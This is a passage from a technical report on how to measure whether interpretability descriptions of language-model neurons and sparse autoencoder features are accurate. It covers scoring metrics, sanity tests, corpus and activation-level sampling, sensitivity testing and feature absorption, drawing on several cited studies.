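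These numbers conflict less than they seem to. Only 0.17% of the images showed Monarchs. If a neuron fires on 92% of Monarchs and 10% of other images, the odds formula implies that Monarchs account for about 2% of its firings in this set, and 90% in a set that is half Monarchs.

The measure did worse when the difference between the two average activations was divided by their sum. In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons tested scored above 0.9 on this version, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 among their top 60 images. A neuron that responds to a single image in the dataset gets the maximum score of 1.

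Gale and colleagues concluded that AlexNet's hidden layers contain no object detectors. Their evidence is strong for the categories AlexNet was trained to classify but weaker for other concepts. They themselves suggest that the butterfly neuron responds to some unknown pattern that is more common on Monarchs than elsewhere.

### Two sanity tests for scores

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores themselves more systematically. In their framework, evaluating a description means comparing a list of the feature's activations with a list of the concept's labels for the same inputs. Evaluations can differ in the score, the source of the labels, the dataset, and whether each list entry stands for a whole input or a part of one, such as a token or pixel. They fitted 19 published methods into this framework and compared 18 scores.

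In their example, a neuron responds only to the pets among six animal photographs. Sensitivity alone can't rule out "dog" as a description of the neuron, and precision alone can't rule out "animal". IoU is highest for the right description, at 1 for "pet", compared with 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

The two tests apply the same idea to any feature whose concept is known. The missing-labels test removes half of the positive labels at random, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding them to random inputs, as if the description were too broad. A useful score should drop in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues required the score to drop by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of features. They ran the tests on eight combinations of model and dataset, covering images and text, and on simulated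 features that match their concepts perfectly. Swapping a category for a broader or narrower one gave similar results, so random label changes are a fair substitute for real ones.

They also compared the scores on features with known roles, such as the final-layer neurons that stand for a classifier's categories. They scored every pair of feature and candidate description, then measured how well each score ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones. A perfect ranking gets 1 and guessing gets about 0. The table gives average results for the main scores, using this report's terms.

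| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when labels were added | Ranking of known descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC (firing as the truth) | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Sensitivity | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
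| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| Precision | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

Of the 18 scores, only those in the first five rows passed both tests. Cosine similarity is correlation without first subtracting the averages. The AUPRC that passed treats the feature's firing as the truth and the label as the guess. The version defined earlier, which ranks inputs by activation, was borderline. It failed only in a simulation where the concept was present in half of the inputs, so doubling the labels made almost every input positive.

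AUROC fails because missing labels affect it less as the concept becomes rarer. Suppose a concept occurs in 1,000 of a million tokens and a feature detects it perfectly. If we remove 500 labels, half of the feature's firings count as false alarms and precision falls from 1 to 0.5. But those 500 false alarms are only 0.05% of the 999,500 tokens that now count as negative, so AUROC falls from 1 to 0.99975. A description that covers half of the concept therefore scores almost as well as the right one, and a little label noise could easily reverse their ranking. If we instead treat the feature's firings as the truth, extra labels barely change AUROC, so it fails the extra-labels test.

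This doesn't contradict Richardson and colleagues. AUROC correctly measures how well a feature separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it. For a rare concept, though, most inputs without it are easy to reject, and they dominate the result.

Top-and-random sampling fails for a different reason. To reduce labeling, many evaluations score a feature on its strongest activations and a few random inputs, especially when a language model does the scoring. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each. If the concept occurs in 0.1% of inputs, the extra-labels test adds labels to about 0.1% of the rest, and the chance that any of them appears among 25 random inputs is about 2.5%. In the simulation at that base rate, the correlation fell in 2.7% of trials. The sample almost never includes an input where the concept is present and the feature is inactive, so it can't be used to detect a description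 that is too broad.

Oikarinen and colleagues point out that a score that passes the two sanity tests may still have other faults. For example, when they added 1 to every activation of a set of concept neurons, which doesn't change what the neurons detect, cosine similarity's result on the ranking task fell from 0.90 to 0.04. They recommend correlation instead. They also caution that the ranking task relied mostly on final-layer neurons, which may differ from those in hidden layers, and that the framework covers what makes a feature fire but not how the feature affects the output. The sanity test results are probably more general, because the failures follow arithmetically from the concepts being rare.

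A score that is insensitive to missing labels can be useful when the ordinary text used as negatives contains unlabelled mentions of the concept. Such mentions barely change AUROC and the mean activation difference, which is why these scores are popular for tests whose positives are written by a language model. They still need to be paired with a score that can detect when a description is too narrow.

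### Balanced and natural test sets

Test sets often contain equal numbers of inputs with and without the concept. This helps when only a few inputs can be labelled, because a random sample contains few examples of a rare concept. Finding 100 Arabic tokens in Bricken and colleagues' corpus, for example, would require sampling about 77,000 tokens at random. A balanced set measures sensitivity well, but it has two weaknesses for measuring false alarms.

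One problem is that the test set contains too few negatives. Suppose the Arabic feature raises no false alarms on 1,000 non-Arabic tokens. Its precision on the test set is 100%, but the result is statistically compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 0.3%. At 70% sensitivity, a rate of 0.3% would mean a precision of only 23% at the natural base rate.

Balancing can also undo the benefit of choosing a good score. If half of the perfect feature's 1,000 labels are missing, and we sample equal numbers of inputs labelled positive and negative, only one negative in 2,000 will come from the half of the concept that the labels miss. F1, IoU and correlation will all be close to 1, although each would be clearly lower on the full dataset. A description that is too broad still lowers these scores, because the feature is inactive on many of the labelled positives. A balanced set can therefore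 show that "animal" is too broad a description for a pet neuron, but it may fail to show that "dog" is too narrow.

Measuring precision directly on natural text is usually less work. Running the feature takes little compute, so a researcher can run it on millions of tokens and label only a random sample of those on which it fires. The researcher can measure sensitivity on a separate set of positives, as long as they resemble the ones in the natural text, then use the two figures to calculate F1 at the natural base rate. The odds formula can be used to convert the precision to other base rates.

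Correlation also needs labels on inputs that don't activate the feature, but the sample doesn't have to be uniform. In their crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues corrected for uneven sampling by reweighting the images. An image that was 50 times as likely to be chosen as in a uniform sample counted for one fiftieth as much. Their method needed only a thirtieth of the labels to reach about the same accuracy as uniform sampling. Choosing images by activation alone worked less well but still clearly beat uniform sampling, and it doesn't need a second model.

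Weighting also corrects the top-and-random method, provided that every input has some chance of selection. If silent inputs can never enter the sample, no weighting can account for the misses among them. If some inputs have only a small chance of selection, the estimate is right on average but can be unstable. A silent image with a hundredth of the usual chance counts a hundred times as much if it is chosen, so one labelling error on it can noticeably change the result.

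## Checking whether the concept is present when the feature fires

To check a feature's precision, a researcher collects passages on which it fires, describes what they have in common (or has a language model do so), and then rates new passages against that description.

Most errors in this check come from how the passages are chosen. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 will fire about 1,000 times in ten million tokens, which is more than people want to read. Researchers have commonly read only the ten or twenty passages with the highest activations, from whichever corpus was available. Both the corpus and the activation level can change which concept the reader thinks the feature tracks.

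### The choice of corpus

The best-known warning comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Bolukbasi and colleagues ran BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, a question-answering dataset built on Wikipedia, Wikipedia itself, and a collection of novels. For each neuron they studied, they took the ten sentences in each corpus that activated it most, and annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten. The annotators found one in more than 80% of these sets but in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences, so they weren't simply finding patterns in any set they were shown.

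The pattern changed with the corpus. A neuron had about 2.5 different patterns on average, and directions that combined several neurons also changed pattern between corpora. A description based on a single corpus would have been clear and well supported, but wrong about what the neuron does on other corpora.

One cause is that each corpus is a narrow slice of English and occupies its own region of activation space. Suppose a direction's activation rises by one point if a sentence is about sport and by one point if it is a question. In a corpus made up entirely of questions, the top sentences are all about sport. In a corpus of match reports, the top sentences are the few questions. Someone who reads only one corpus would describe its top sentences correctly but miss the full rule.

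The other main cause is what Bolukbasi and colleagues call local coherence. Sentences with similar activations tend to have similar meanings, and the ten sentences furthest along a direction often lie close together in activation space, so they tend to resemble each other even if the direction as a whole corresponds to no concept. Annotator error also contributes a little, and the 14% for random sets is a rough estimate of how much. Few of the directions they tested kept one meaning across all the corpora.

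SAE features ought to be less exposed to this. A BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, so every corpus has ten sentences that activate it most, whereas an SAE feature can be inactive throughout a corpus that lacks its concept. The evidence is incomplete, though. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had a language model describe SAE features and scored the descriptions. The scores hardly depended on whether the examples came from the SAE's own training data. That is mildly reassuring, but similar scores don't mean similar descriptions, and the BERT annotators also found good patterns in every corpus. A direct test would describe each feature from one corpus and rate how well that description fits the examples where the feature fires in another.

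More worryingly, Paulo and colleagues found that many features rarely fire on some corpora. On ten million tokens of web text, 30% of the features in an SAE with 131,000 entries, trained on Gemma 2 9B, fired no more than 200 times, and 15% never fired. On the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, the figures were 15% and 1%. In a smaller SAE with 16,000 entries, only about 10% of features fired so rarely on the web text. Paulo and colleagues think this suggests that the larger SAE had learned more features specific to its training data. Part of the effect came from cutting the text into short passages of 256 tokens. With passages of 1,024 tokens, only 5% of features never fired. Even so, a feature whose precision was measured on one corpus may hardly fire on another.

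Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated some of Anthropic's experiments with open SAEs for Llama 3.1. They reproduced the basic results, but they also found unusual activation patterns, such as a coffee feature activating on coffins, and features on similar themes that were hard to tell apart.

The easiest precaution is to read a feature's strongest examples from several corpora that differ in subject and style. If the same description fits all of them, the BERT problem is much less likely. If not, the feature may still be a good detector within one kind of text, and the description should specify that kind.

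### The choice of activation level

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, May 2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model, and measured how precision varies with activation. They picked four features with simple descriptions: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure, and popular tourist attractions. For each, they drew roughly 1,000 activations from the SAE's training text and had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text fitted the description.

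The strongest activations all fitted closely. As activations got weaker, the fit got worse. Strong activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature were nearly all on mentions of the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues offer five possible explanations, which have different consequences for someone who wants to use the feature:

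- The activation may express the model's confidence that the concept is present. Weak firings would then be weak evidence, but still usable.
- The feature may respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ideas. In that case the threshold decides how broad the concept is.
- The SAE may have failed to separate the concept from its neighbours, which better training might fix.
- Other features may interfere. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, an activation of 20 along one adds 2 to the projection on the other. Weak firings would then depend partly on whatever else is in the text.
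- The description may be slightly wrong, in a way that shows up mainly at weak activations. Rewriting it would then help more than changing the threshold.

Their data don't show which of these explanations is right, and several could be true of one feature, but some could be checked. If interference is the cause, weak firings should occur when a feature with a similar direction is strongly active. If the description is bad, a better one should raise the ratings without any change to the feature.

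Templeton and colleagues don't think the weak activations matter much. They expect very weak ones to carry little meaning, and report that rounding them down to zero can improve precision without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. They also argue that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most.

Simple arithmetic suggests that weak activations matter little for reconstruction. Suppose that on one token, 10 features have an activation of 10 and another 200 have an activation of 0.5. If all the feature directions are perpendicular and of length 1, the strong activations contribute 10 × 10² = 1,000 to the squared length of the sum and the weak ones contribute 200 × 0.5² = 50, so removing the weak ones changes little. Their effect on behaviour is less certain, because a later layer may add up activations without squaring them, and in this example each group adds up to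 100. If the weak activations all pushed the output the same way, they could matter as much as the strong ones, though we have no particular reason to expect that they do.

The reply works much less well for detection. If every nonzero activation counts as a firing, weak activations count as much as strong ones and lower the precision, however little they affect the model. Weak firings may still be informative, though. In Paulo and Belrose's puzzle, a judge could often pick out the weakly activating passage, which suggests a difference in content. But a weak firing of the Arabic-script feature was still about 260 times as likely on an Arabic token as on any other. Rounding such activations to zero would therefore remove real detections as well as false alarms. I would accept the reply as a claim about explaining the model, but ask anyone who relies on it for detection to state the threshold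 and measure sensitivity above it.

The high ratings for strong activations are also partly circular. If someone writes a description by looking at a feature's strongest examples, other strong examples are likely to fit it, so weaker examples are a harder test of the description.

### Sampling across the range

The remedy is to sort a feature's firings by activation, divide them into bands, and rate a few from each. Suppose the bands are tenths, with equal numbers of firings in each, and the share of passages that fit the description is as follows, from the strongest tenth to the weakest:

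100%, 98%, 95%, 90%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30%, 20%

Someone who reads only the strongest tenth of firings would report a precision of 100%, but precision over all firings is about 69%, the average of the ten bands. With ten ratings per band, 100 in total, the overall estimate would have a margin of error of about 7 points, though the figure for any single band would be very rough. If the bands cover equal ranges of activation instead, they will contain different numbers of firings, and the average has to be weighted by those numbers.

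Early work showed that a feature's score depends on how the test passages are sampled. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), a language model predicted a feature's activations from its description, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Scores were much lower on randomly chosen passages than on a mixture of random passages and the passages that activated the feature most strongly. The SAE features still beat the baselines on the random passages.

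Paulo and colleagues tested how the choice of example passages affects descriptions of features. For each of more than 500 features, they gave 40 short passages to Llama 3.1 70B and asked it for a description. The passages came either from the feature's strongest activations or from its whole range. A judge model then used the description to distinguish 100 passages that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of its range, from 100 that didn't. In one version the judge assessed the whole passage, and in another it decided whether the right tokens were marked.

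Descriptions written from the strongest examples were short and specific. They were better at ruling out passages where the feature didn't fire, but they didn't fit many of the weaker firings, and they fit a smaller share as the activation fell. Descriptions written from the whole range fit the weaker firings better, though some were too broad to be very useful. Paulo and colleagues say that descriptions written from the strongest examples have lower "sensitivity", which this report calls precision.

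They also point out that the difference would disappear if one scored the descriptions only on strong examples. A team that both writes and tests its descriptions with top examples can't discover the problem.

Their automatic scores agree moderately well with human ratings. On 700 passages covering 81 descriptions, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for the marked-token score and 0.59 for the whole-passage score. Two methods that need less compute, one of which compared numerical representations of the description and the passage, had correlations of only 0.32 and 0.34. These two may be good enough for finding hopeless descriptions, but they are a poor basis for reporting a feature's precision.

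Anthropic has tried a related test of whether a feature's strongest examples predict its other examples. Claude sees the strongest examples of two features and one further passage, then chooses which feature the passage activates. This is fairly easy when the features are paired at random, because they are usually unrelated. Pairs of closely related features are harder and more informative, because an SAE often contains clusters of features that seem to mean the same thing but fire in different contexts.

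Sampling the whole range sometimes turns up two or three unrelated groups of passages. It is then better to describe each group separately than to write one description that covers them all. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) proposes a method that gives a feature several descriptions instead of assuming it has one meaning.

### Comparing neurons with SAE features

The four features in the Claude study were chosen for their simplicity, so they can't show how precise a typical SAE feature is. Templeton and colleagues assessed typical features by comparing random SAE features with random neurons, and found that the SAE features' activations fitted their descriptions significantly better. More recent work scores features against labelled datasets, so it doesn't need descriptions.

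Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, used five datasets whose inputs fall into classes, such as parts of speech, news topics, or the 14 categories of DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries. They first measured overlap between classes by listing the 80 units with the highest average activation for each class and counting the units that appeared on every list. For parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% among Gemma 2 2B's own neurons and 18% among the features of an SAE with 16,000 entries.

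A unit can respond to two classes and still tell them apart, if its activations are around 2 for one and around 10 for the other. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of activations. Their separability score starts from entropy, *H*, which measures how spread out a distribution is. For *k* classes,

JSD = *H*(all classes mixed equally) − average *H* of the separate classes

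separability = √(JSD / log₂ *k*)

If a unit's activations have the same distribution in every class, mixing the distributions changes nothing and the score is 0. If the distributions never overlap, the score is 1. An on/off unit that fires on 80% of one class and 20% of another scores 0.53. The table gives the average score over all units. The DeepSeek model is a version of Llama 8B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

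| | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | DBpedia | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma neurons | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Gemma SAE, 16,000 entries | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemma SAE, 65,000 entries | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek neurons | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek SAE | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The SAE features score higher in every column, but it is hard to tell by how much, because a unit whose activations all belong to a single class automatically gets 1. A feature that fires once in the whole dataset therefore gets a perfect score. With four equally common parts of speech, a feature that fires at random on two words has a one in four chance of a perfect score. This rule almost never helps dense neurons but may often help SAE features, especially in the SAEs that did best, which are wide and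 have few active features.

The rule can greatly change a feature's score. Suppose a feature fires on 1% of one class and never on the other. Its score is 0.07 if the formula counts silent inputs as activations of zero, but 1 under the rule. In a separate experiment on suppressing concepts, Fereidouni and colleagues excluded SAE features that fired on fewer than 10% of a concept's inputs. Applying the same filter to the separability score would show how much of the gap is due to rare features.

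That experiment offers some independent support. The higher the separability, the easier it was to suppress one class without damaging the model's accuracy on the others (correlation 0.77). But the calculation pooled neurons and SAE features, so a general difference between the two groups could account for much of the correlation.

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, ask a stricter question: does one feature hold the concept on its own? Their Feature Monosemanticity Score uses simple decision trees to separate inputs with and without a concept, and has three parts. Capacity is the accuracy of the best single feature. The local score is twice the drop in accuracy when that feature is removed and the next best takes over. The global score is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy from adding more features. The final score is

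capacity × (local + global) / 2

For one SAE trained on Llama 3, the best feature had an accuracy of 0.75. Removing that feature lowered accuracy by only 5 points, which gave a local score of 0.10. The global score was 0.79, and the overall score was 0.34. Across tests on toxicity, Shakespearean style and private information, ordinary SAEs averaged 0.27, while SAEs trained with labels to reserve one feature for each concept averaged 0.52, according to the project page for *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*.

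In practice, the scale behind those figures doesn't start at zero. If no feature carries any information about the concept, accuracy is 0.5 at every step, so the local score is 0 and the global score is 1. The formula then gives 0.5 × (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.25, which is barely below the average for ordinary SAEs. Two identical features that each detect the concept perfectly get 0.5, because removing one doesn't lower accuracy. A middling score can mean that the best feature is poor, or that it is excellent and has a duplicate, so anyone checking a particular feature should look at the capacity first.

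Both scores also have the BERT problem, because they compare only the classes in the dataset. A feature that fires on both toxic comments and Korean text will seem to detect only toxicity if the dataset contains no Korean.

Other scores don't need labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores features in image models by using a second network to measure how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another, giving more weight to stronger activations. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs neither labels nor a second network. These scores are useful for sorting through thousands of features but, like Paulo and Belrose's puzzle, they don't identify what the activating inputs share.

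### Features that fire on a pure subset

A feature can pass all of these checks and still miss most of its concept. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 harmful requests, and a feature fires on ten of them, all about picking locks, and on nothing else. Its precision for "harmful requests" is 100% at every activation level, but it misses 99% of the requests.

Raters might notice that all ten passages are about locks and choose a narrower description, but the subset is not always so easy to see. Anthropic gives the example of a "flower" feature that fires on text about one kind of flower but not another, even though the feature's description seems to fit both equally well. Tian and colleagues found eight SAE features whose descriptions scored above 0.9 on the usual interpretability test, but which fired on none of the new passages written to resemble the features' own examples. For three of the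 eight, this may be partly because the new passages began with the text that was supposed to activate the feature.

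## Checking whether the feature fires when the concept is present

A feature's misses are harder to find than its false alarms, because the false alarms are all among its firings, while the misses could be anywhere in the rest of the corpus. Suppose a concept appears in 2,000 of a million passages, and a feature fires on 1,000 passages, 800 of which contain the concept. Someone who reads 100 of the firings will see about 20 false alarms. The 1,200 misses are spread over the 999,000 passages where the feature did not fire, so a reader would have to go through more than 800 of those, on average, to find each miss.

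To measure sensitivity, a tester needs inputs that contain the concept and has to find them without using the feature. If the tester collected only inputs on which the feature fired, the measured sensitivity would be 100% no matter how many other instances the feature missed. Researchers have searched ordinary text for the concept, or had a language model write text that either fits the feature's description or resembles examples on which the feature fires. The results range from features that miss most instances of their concept to an average sensitivity above 90%, largely because the methods test features on different kinds of text.

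### Searching ordinary text

In July 2024, Turner, Jermyn and Batson of Anthropic tested the features that Templeton and colleagues had described two months earlier for four concepts: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. For each concept, they prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score the relevance of 160,000 passages of 128 tokens from 0 to 10, considering how often each passage mentioned the concept and how central the concept was. Different versions of Claude gave similar scores, and human spot checks mostly agreed with them.

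The team kept the passages that Claude had rated 9 or 10 and ran the model on each of them together with its surrounding text. A feature counted as firing if it was active on even one token, but the features still did not fire on most of these passages. The brain-sciences feature did not fire on a passage, rated 10, about proteins that stop nerve fibres from growing through scars. The transit feature did not fire on a discussion of ring roads and tunnel-boring machines. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to test, even in 160,000 passages.

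Some of these misses are debatable, though the one on the nerve-fibre passage is much less so. The tourist-attraction feature did not fire on a passage about the history and design of Angkor Wat, the temple complex in Cambodia. Claude rated the passage 9, while noting that the text never explicitly discusses tourism. This is a miss if the concept is "famous places that tourists visit", but not if it is "writing about tourism".

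The team also counted how many of the kept passages activated each of the other features in the dictionary. By this count, the well-known features ranked roughly in the top 0.1 to 10%, but far from the best. For brain sciences, the most sensitive feature seemed to respond to descriptions of experimental methods in studies of human subjects, many of which have nothing to do with brains. For transit, nobody could work out what the most sensitive feature meant. Only tourist attractions had a good candidate, a feature for the history of such places, which fired on every passage rated 9 or 10 but missed some with lower ratings.

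Searching real text measures how sensitive the feature is to the concept in the varied forms it actually takes. The main drawback is the amount of text required. If a concept appears in one passage in 100,000, rating 160,000 passages will turn up only one or two examples, and the labeller's false positives may outnumber them.

### Writing text from a description

A language model can write as many examples of a rare concept as a tester wants. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, used this approach to check descriptions that GPT-4 had written for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They drew 300 neurons from the 0.6% whose descriptions best allowed GPT-4 to predict their activations. For each of these neurons, the correlation between predicted and actual activations was at least 0.8.

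To look for misses, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and write a sentence containing each one. To look for false alarms, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text fit the description. They judged more than 95% of the sentences valid and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

The neurons had an average sensitivity of 0.64 and an average precision of 0.50. (Huang and colleagues, like Oikarinen and colleagues, call sensitivity "precision" and precision "recall".) One neuron that supposedly detected days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia that mentioned no day. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues copied the activations of neurons with similar descriptions from one input to another. On most tasks, this changed the model's answers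 in the expected way about as often as copying the activations of randomly chosen neurons did.

The descriptions had scored well earlier because the earlier test checked GPT-4's predictions on only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. When the concept is rare, samples like this almost never include a passage where the concept appears but the neuron doesn't fire, whereas sentences written from the description do. If a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001", about half of the sentences will contain "2001" and reveal the error. The earlier scores had a correlation of only −0.1 with the F1 scores in the new test, although the narrow range of scores among these 300 neurons would have weakened any relationship.

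The result also depends on how one reads the description. GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If the neuron fires on every period and nothing else, and half of the test sentences end in periods and half in question marks, its sensitivity is 100% if the description means periods but 50% if it means all sentence-ending punctuation. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", which can cover almost anything. For a neuron, these problems count against the description, but a low score for an SAE feature could also mean that training produced a bad detector.

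### Writing text from the feature's own examples

Tian and colleagues avoid that ambiguity by leaving out the description. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the SAE on two million tokens of text and collect 15 snippets on which the feature fires. Ten are its strongest examples, and the other five come from a random draw that favours stronger activations. Each snippet consists of the token on which the feature fires and ten tokens on either side.
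2. Show the snippets to GPT-4.1-mini and ask for new texts that keep what the snippets have in common and vary in the same ways.
3. Run the model on ten of these new texts and check whether the feature fires.
4. Divide the number of texts on which it fires by ten.

The method can test only features that pass two filters. A feature must fire often enough to supply 15 snippets, and at least 90% of its snippets must still activate it after being cut to 21 tokens. Together, the filters removed 51% of the features sampled from SAEs with 65,000 entries and 79% of those from SAEs with a million. The remaining features are more common, and probably simpler too, since a feature that depends on something said a paragraph earlier won't fire on such a short snippet.

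The second filter may also raise the scores considerably. In a collection of 112 smaller SAEs, it increased average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98, according to a table in the paper. But that table is hard to reconcile with the main results. SAEs of the plainest design rank near the top for Gemma 2 in the table, although they did worst according to the text.

Most features that passed the filters had high sensitivity. In an SAE with a million entries, though, 82 of the 1,347 features with good descriptions had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Each feature was tested on only ten texts, so some of these low scores are due to chance. A feature that fires on 70% of such texts overall has a 15% chance of firing on five or fewer in a sample of ten. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23 scores of 0.2 or less.

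A low score could also mean that the language model wrote bad imitations. To check this, human judges compared 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature with the feature's real examples, without knowing which texts were which. They rated 79% of the 62 "indistinguishable" from the examples and only one "unrelated". Of 24 texts that did activate the feature, they rated 83% "indistinguishable". With so few texts the percentages are rough, but bad imitations can't explain most of the misses. A smaller problem is that features failed more often when the word meant to activate them came after five or fewer tokens, as it did in about 30% of the generated texts.

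Sensitivity fell as dictionaries got larger. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 entries and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million, so the share of misses roughly doubled. Tian and colleagues still found a fall when they adjusted for how often features fire and when they changed the cut-off for the second filter. They also found one in smaller SAEs of seven different designs. At a given dictionary size, SAEs that allowed more features to be active at once had higher sensitivity.

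### Why the methods disagree

The lock-picking feature from the previous section fires on ten of the 1,000 harmful requests in a corpus, all ten about picking locks. Someone who tests the feature on all 1,000 requests will measure a sensitivity of 1%. If a language model is given the feature's examples and writes more like them, it will write requests about picking locks, and the feature may well fire on all of them. If the model is given only the description "harmful requests" and writes 20 sentences, two of which happen to be about picking locks, the measured sensitivity will be 10%.

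All three figures can be correct, because each is the probability of firing on a different population of texts. For a feature like this one, which never fires outside one part of the concept,

sensitivity to the whole concept = share of the concept in that part × sensitivity within that part

In the example, this is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. A test based on the feature's own examples measures only the last factor. It can show that a feature doesn't reliably detect even the kind of text it normally fires on, but it can't show that this kind of text is a small part of the described concept.

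The published results also differ for reasons other than sampling. Anthropic tested three features with broad descriptions, Huang and colleagues tested neurons in an older model, and Tian and colleagues tested thousands of SAE features after removing those that failed on their own shortened examples. Running all three methods on the same features would show how much of the difference is due to sampling, but nobody has done this yet.

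An auditor who wants to treat an inactive feature as a sign that a concept is absent needs to know how often the feature fires across the full range of the concept. Measuring this requires examples collected independently of the feature, for instance by searching real text. The example-based test is still useful as a quick first check, because a feature that misses half of the texts modelled on its own examples is unlikely to do better on the full range.

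### Splitting and absorption

Two patterns in how SAEs learn features explain many of the misses. When a concept has several subtypes, an SAE may learn a feature for each subtype but none for the whole concept, which researchers call feature splitting. Or it may learn a general feature that doesn't fire on certain subtypes because more specific features fire instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) names this second pattern feature absorption.

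"A is for Absorption" tested SAE features on a concept that a computer can label perfectly, the first letter of a word. The prompts gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter it had to supply. For each letter, the paper compared a linear probe trained on the activations at the new word with the SAE feature whose direction was closest to the probe's. Features in some SAEs identified the first letter much better than features in others, but on average no SAE matched the probes.

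In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words that begin with a capital "L" and another for words that begin with a lowercase "l". Either feature alone misses many words that begin with the letter, but the two together detect them well. The researchers don't consider this kind of splitting much of a problem, because both features are easy to find and understand.

Absorption is harder to notice. Another SAE had a feature that fired on most words beginning with "s", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was silent on "short". A feature for variants of "short" fired instead. Its direction contained only about a fifth as much of the probe's "starts with S" direction as the general feature's did, but it was about five times as active on this word, so it contributed about the same amount. Setting the "short" feature to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for "S" as the answer.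 This had no significant effect when the team first removed the part of the feature's direction that lay along the probe. The model still had the information that "short" begins with "s", but the SAE represented it with the "short" feature instead of the general one.

The reason is that SAE training penalises activity. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction *s* and the word "short" by a direction *h*, which are perpendicular and of length 1. The word "sun" produces the activation *s*, and "short" produces *s* + *h*. An SAE with two entries can rebuild both activations perfectly in two ways:

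| | Activations on "sun" | Activations on "short" | Penalty for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate entries, with directions *s* and *h* | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Absorption, with directions *s* and *s* + *h* | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the general feature does not fire on "short" because its encoder computes the amount of *s* minus the amount of *h*, which is 1 − 1 = 0. If 100 words begin with "s" and ten of them are "short", the total penalty is 110 with separate entries and 100 with absorption. Since both versions rebuild the activations perfectly, training favours absorption. Many SAEs require every direction to have length 1. The absorbing entry then needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41, to produce *s* + *h*, which is still less than the total of 2 with separate entries.

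Chanin and colleagues prove the general result for this setup. If a fraction δ of the general direction moves into the specific entry, the average penalty is

*p*(both) × (2 − δ) + *p*(general only)

where *p*(both) is the share of inputs with both concepts and *p*(general only) is the share with only the general one. The penalty falls steadily as δ rises from 0 to 1, so even a little absorption pays. They also trained small SAEs on artificial data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, the general feature went silent on the specific concept.

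Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general concept varied in the artificial data, the general feature's activation was 1.00 when that concept appeared alone. When the specific concept appeared too, the activation fell to 0.22, or to zero if the general concept was somewhat weaker than usual. An activation of 0.22 is a hit if every nonzero activation counts as firing, but a miss if the threshold is 0.5.

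To measure absorption in real SAEs, the team looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that did not activate the general feature, or any feature in the group if it had split. They counted a word as absorbed if one other feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and its direction overlapped with the probe's. This probably undercounts absorption, because it ignores cases in which several features absorb the concept together or the general feature fires weakly. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more in SAEs that were wider or allowed fewer active features. This fits the fall in sensitivity that Tian and colleagues measured, although first letters are an unusual concept, with very many subtypes.

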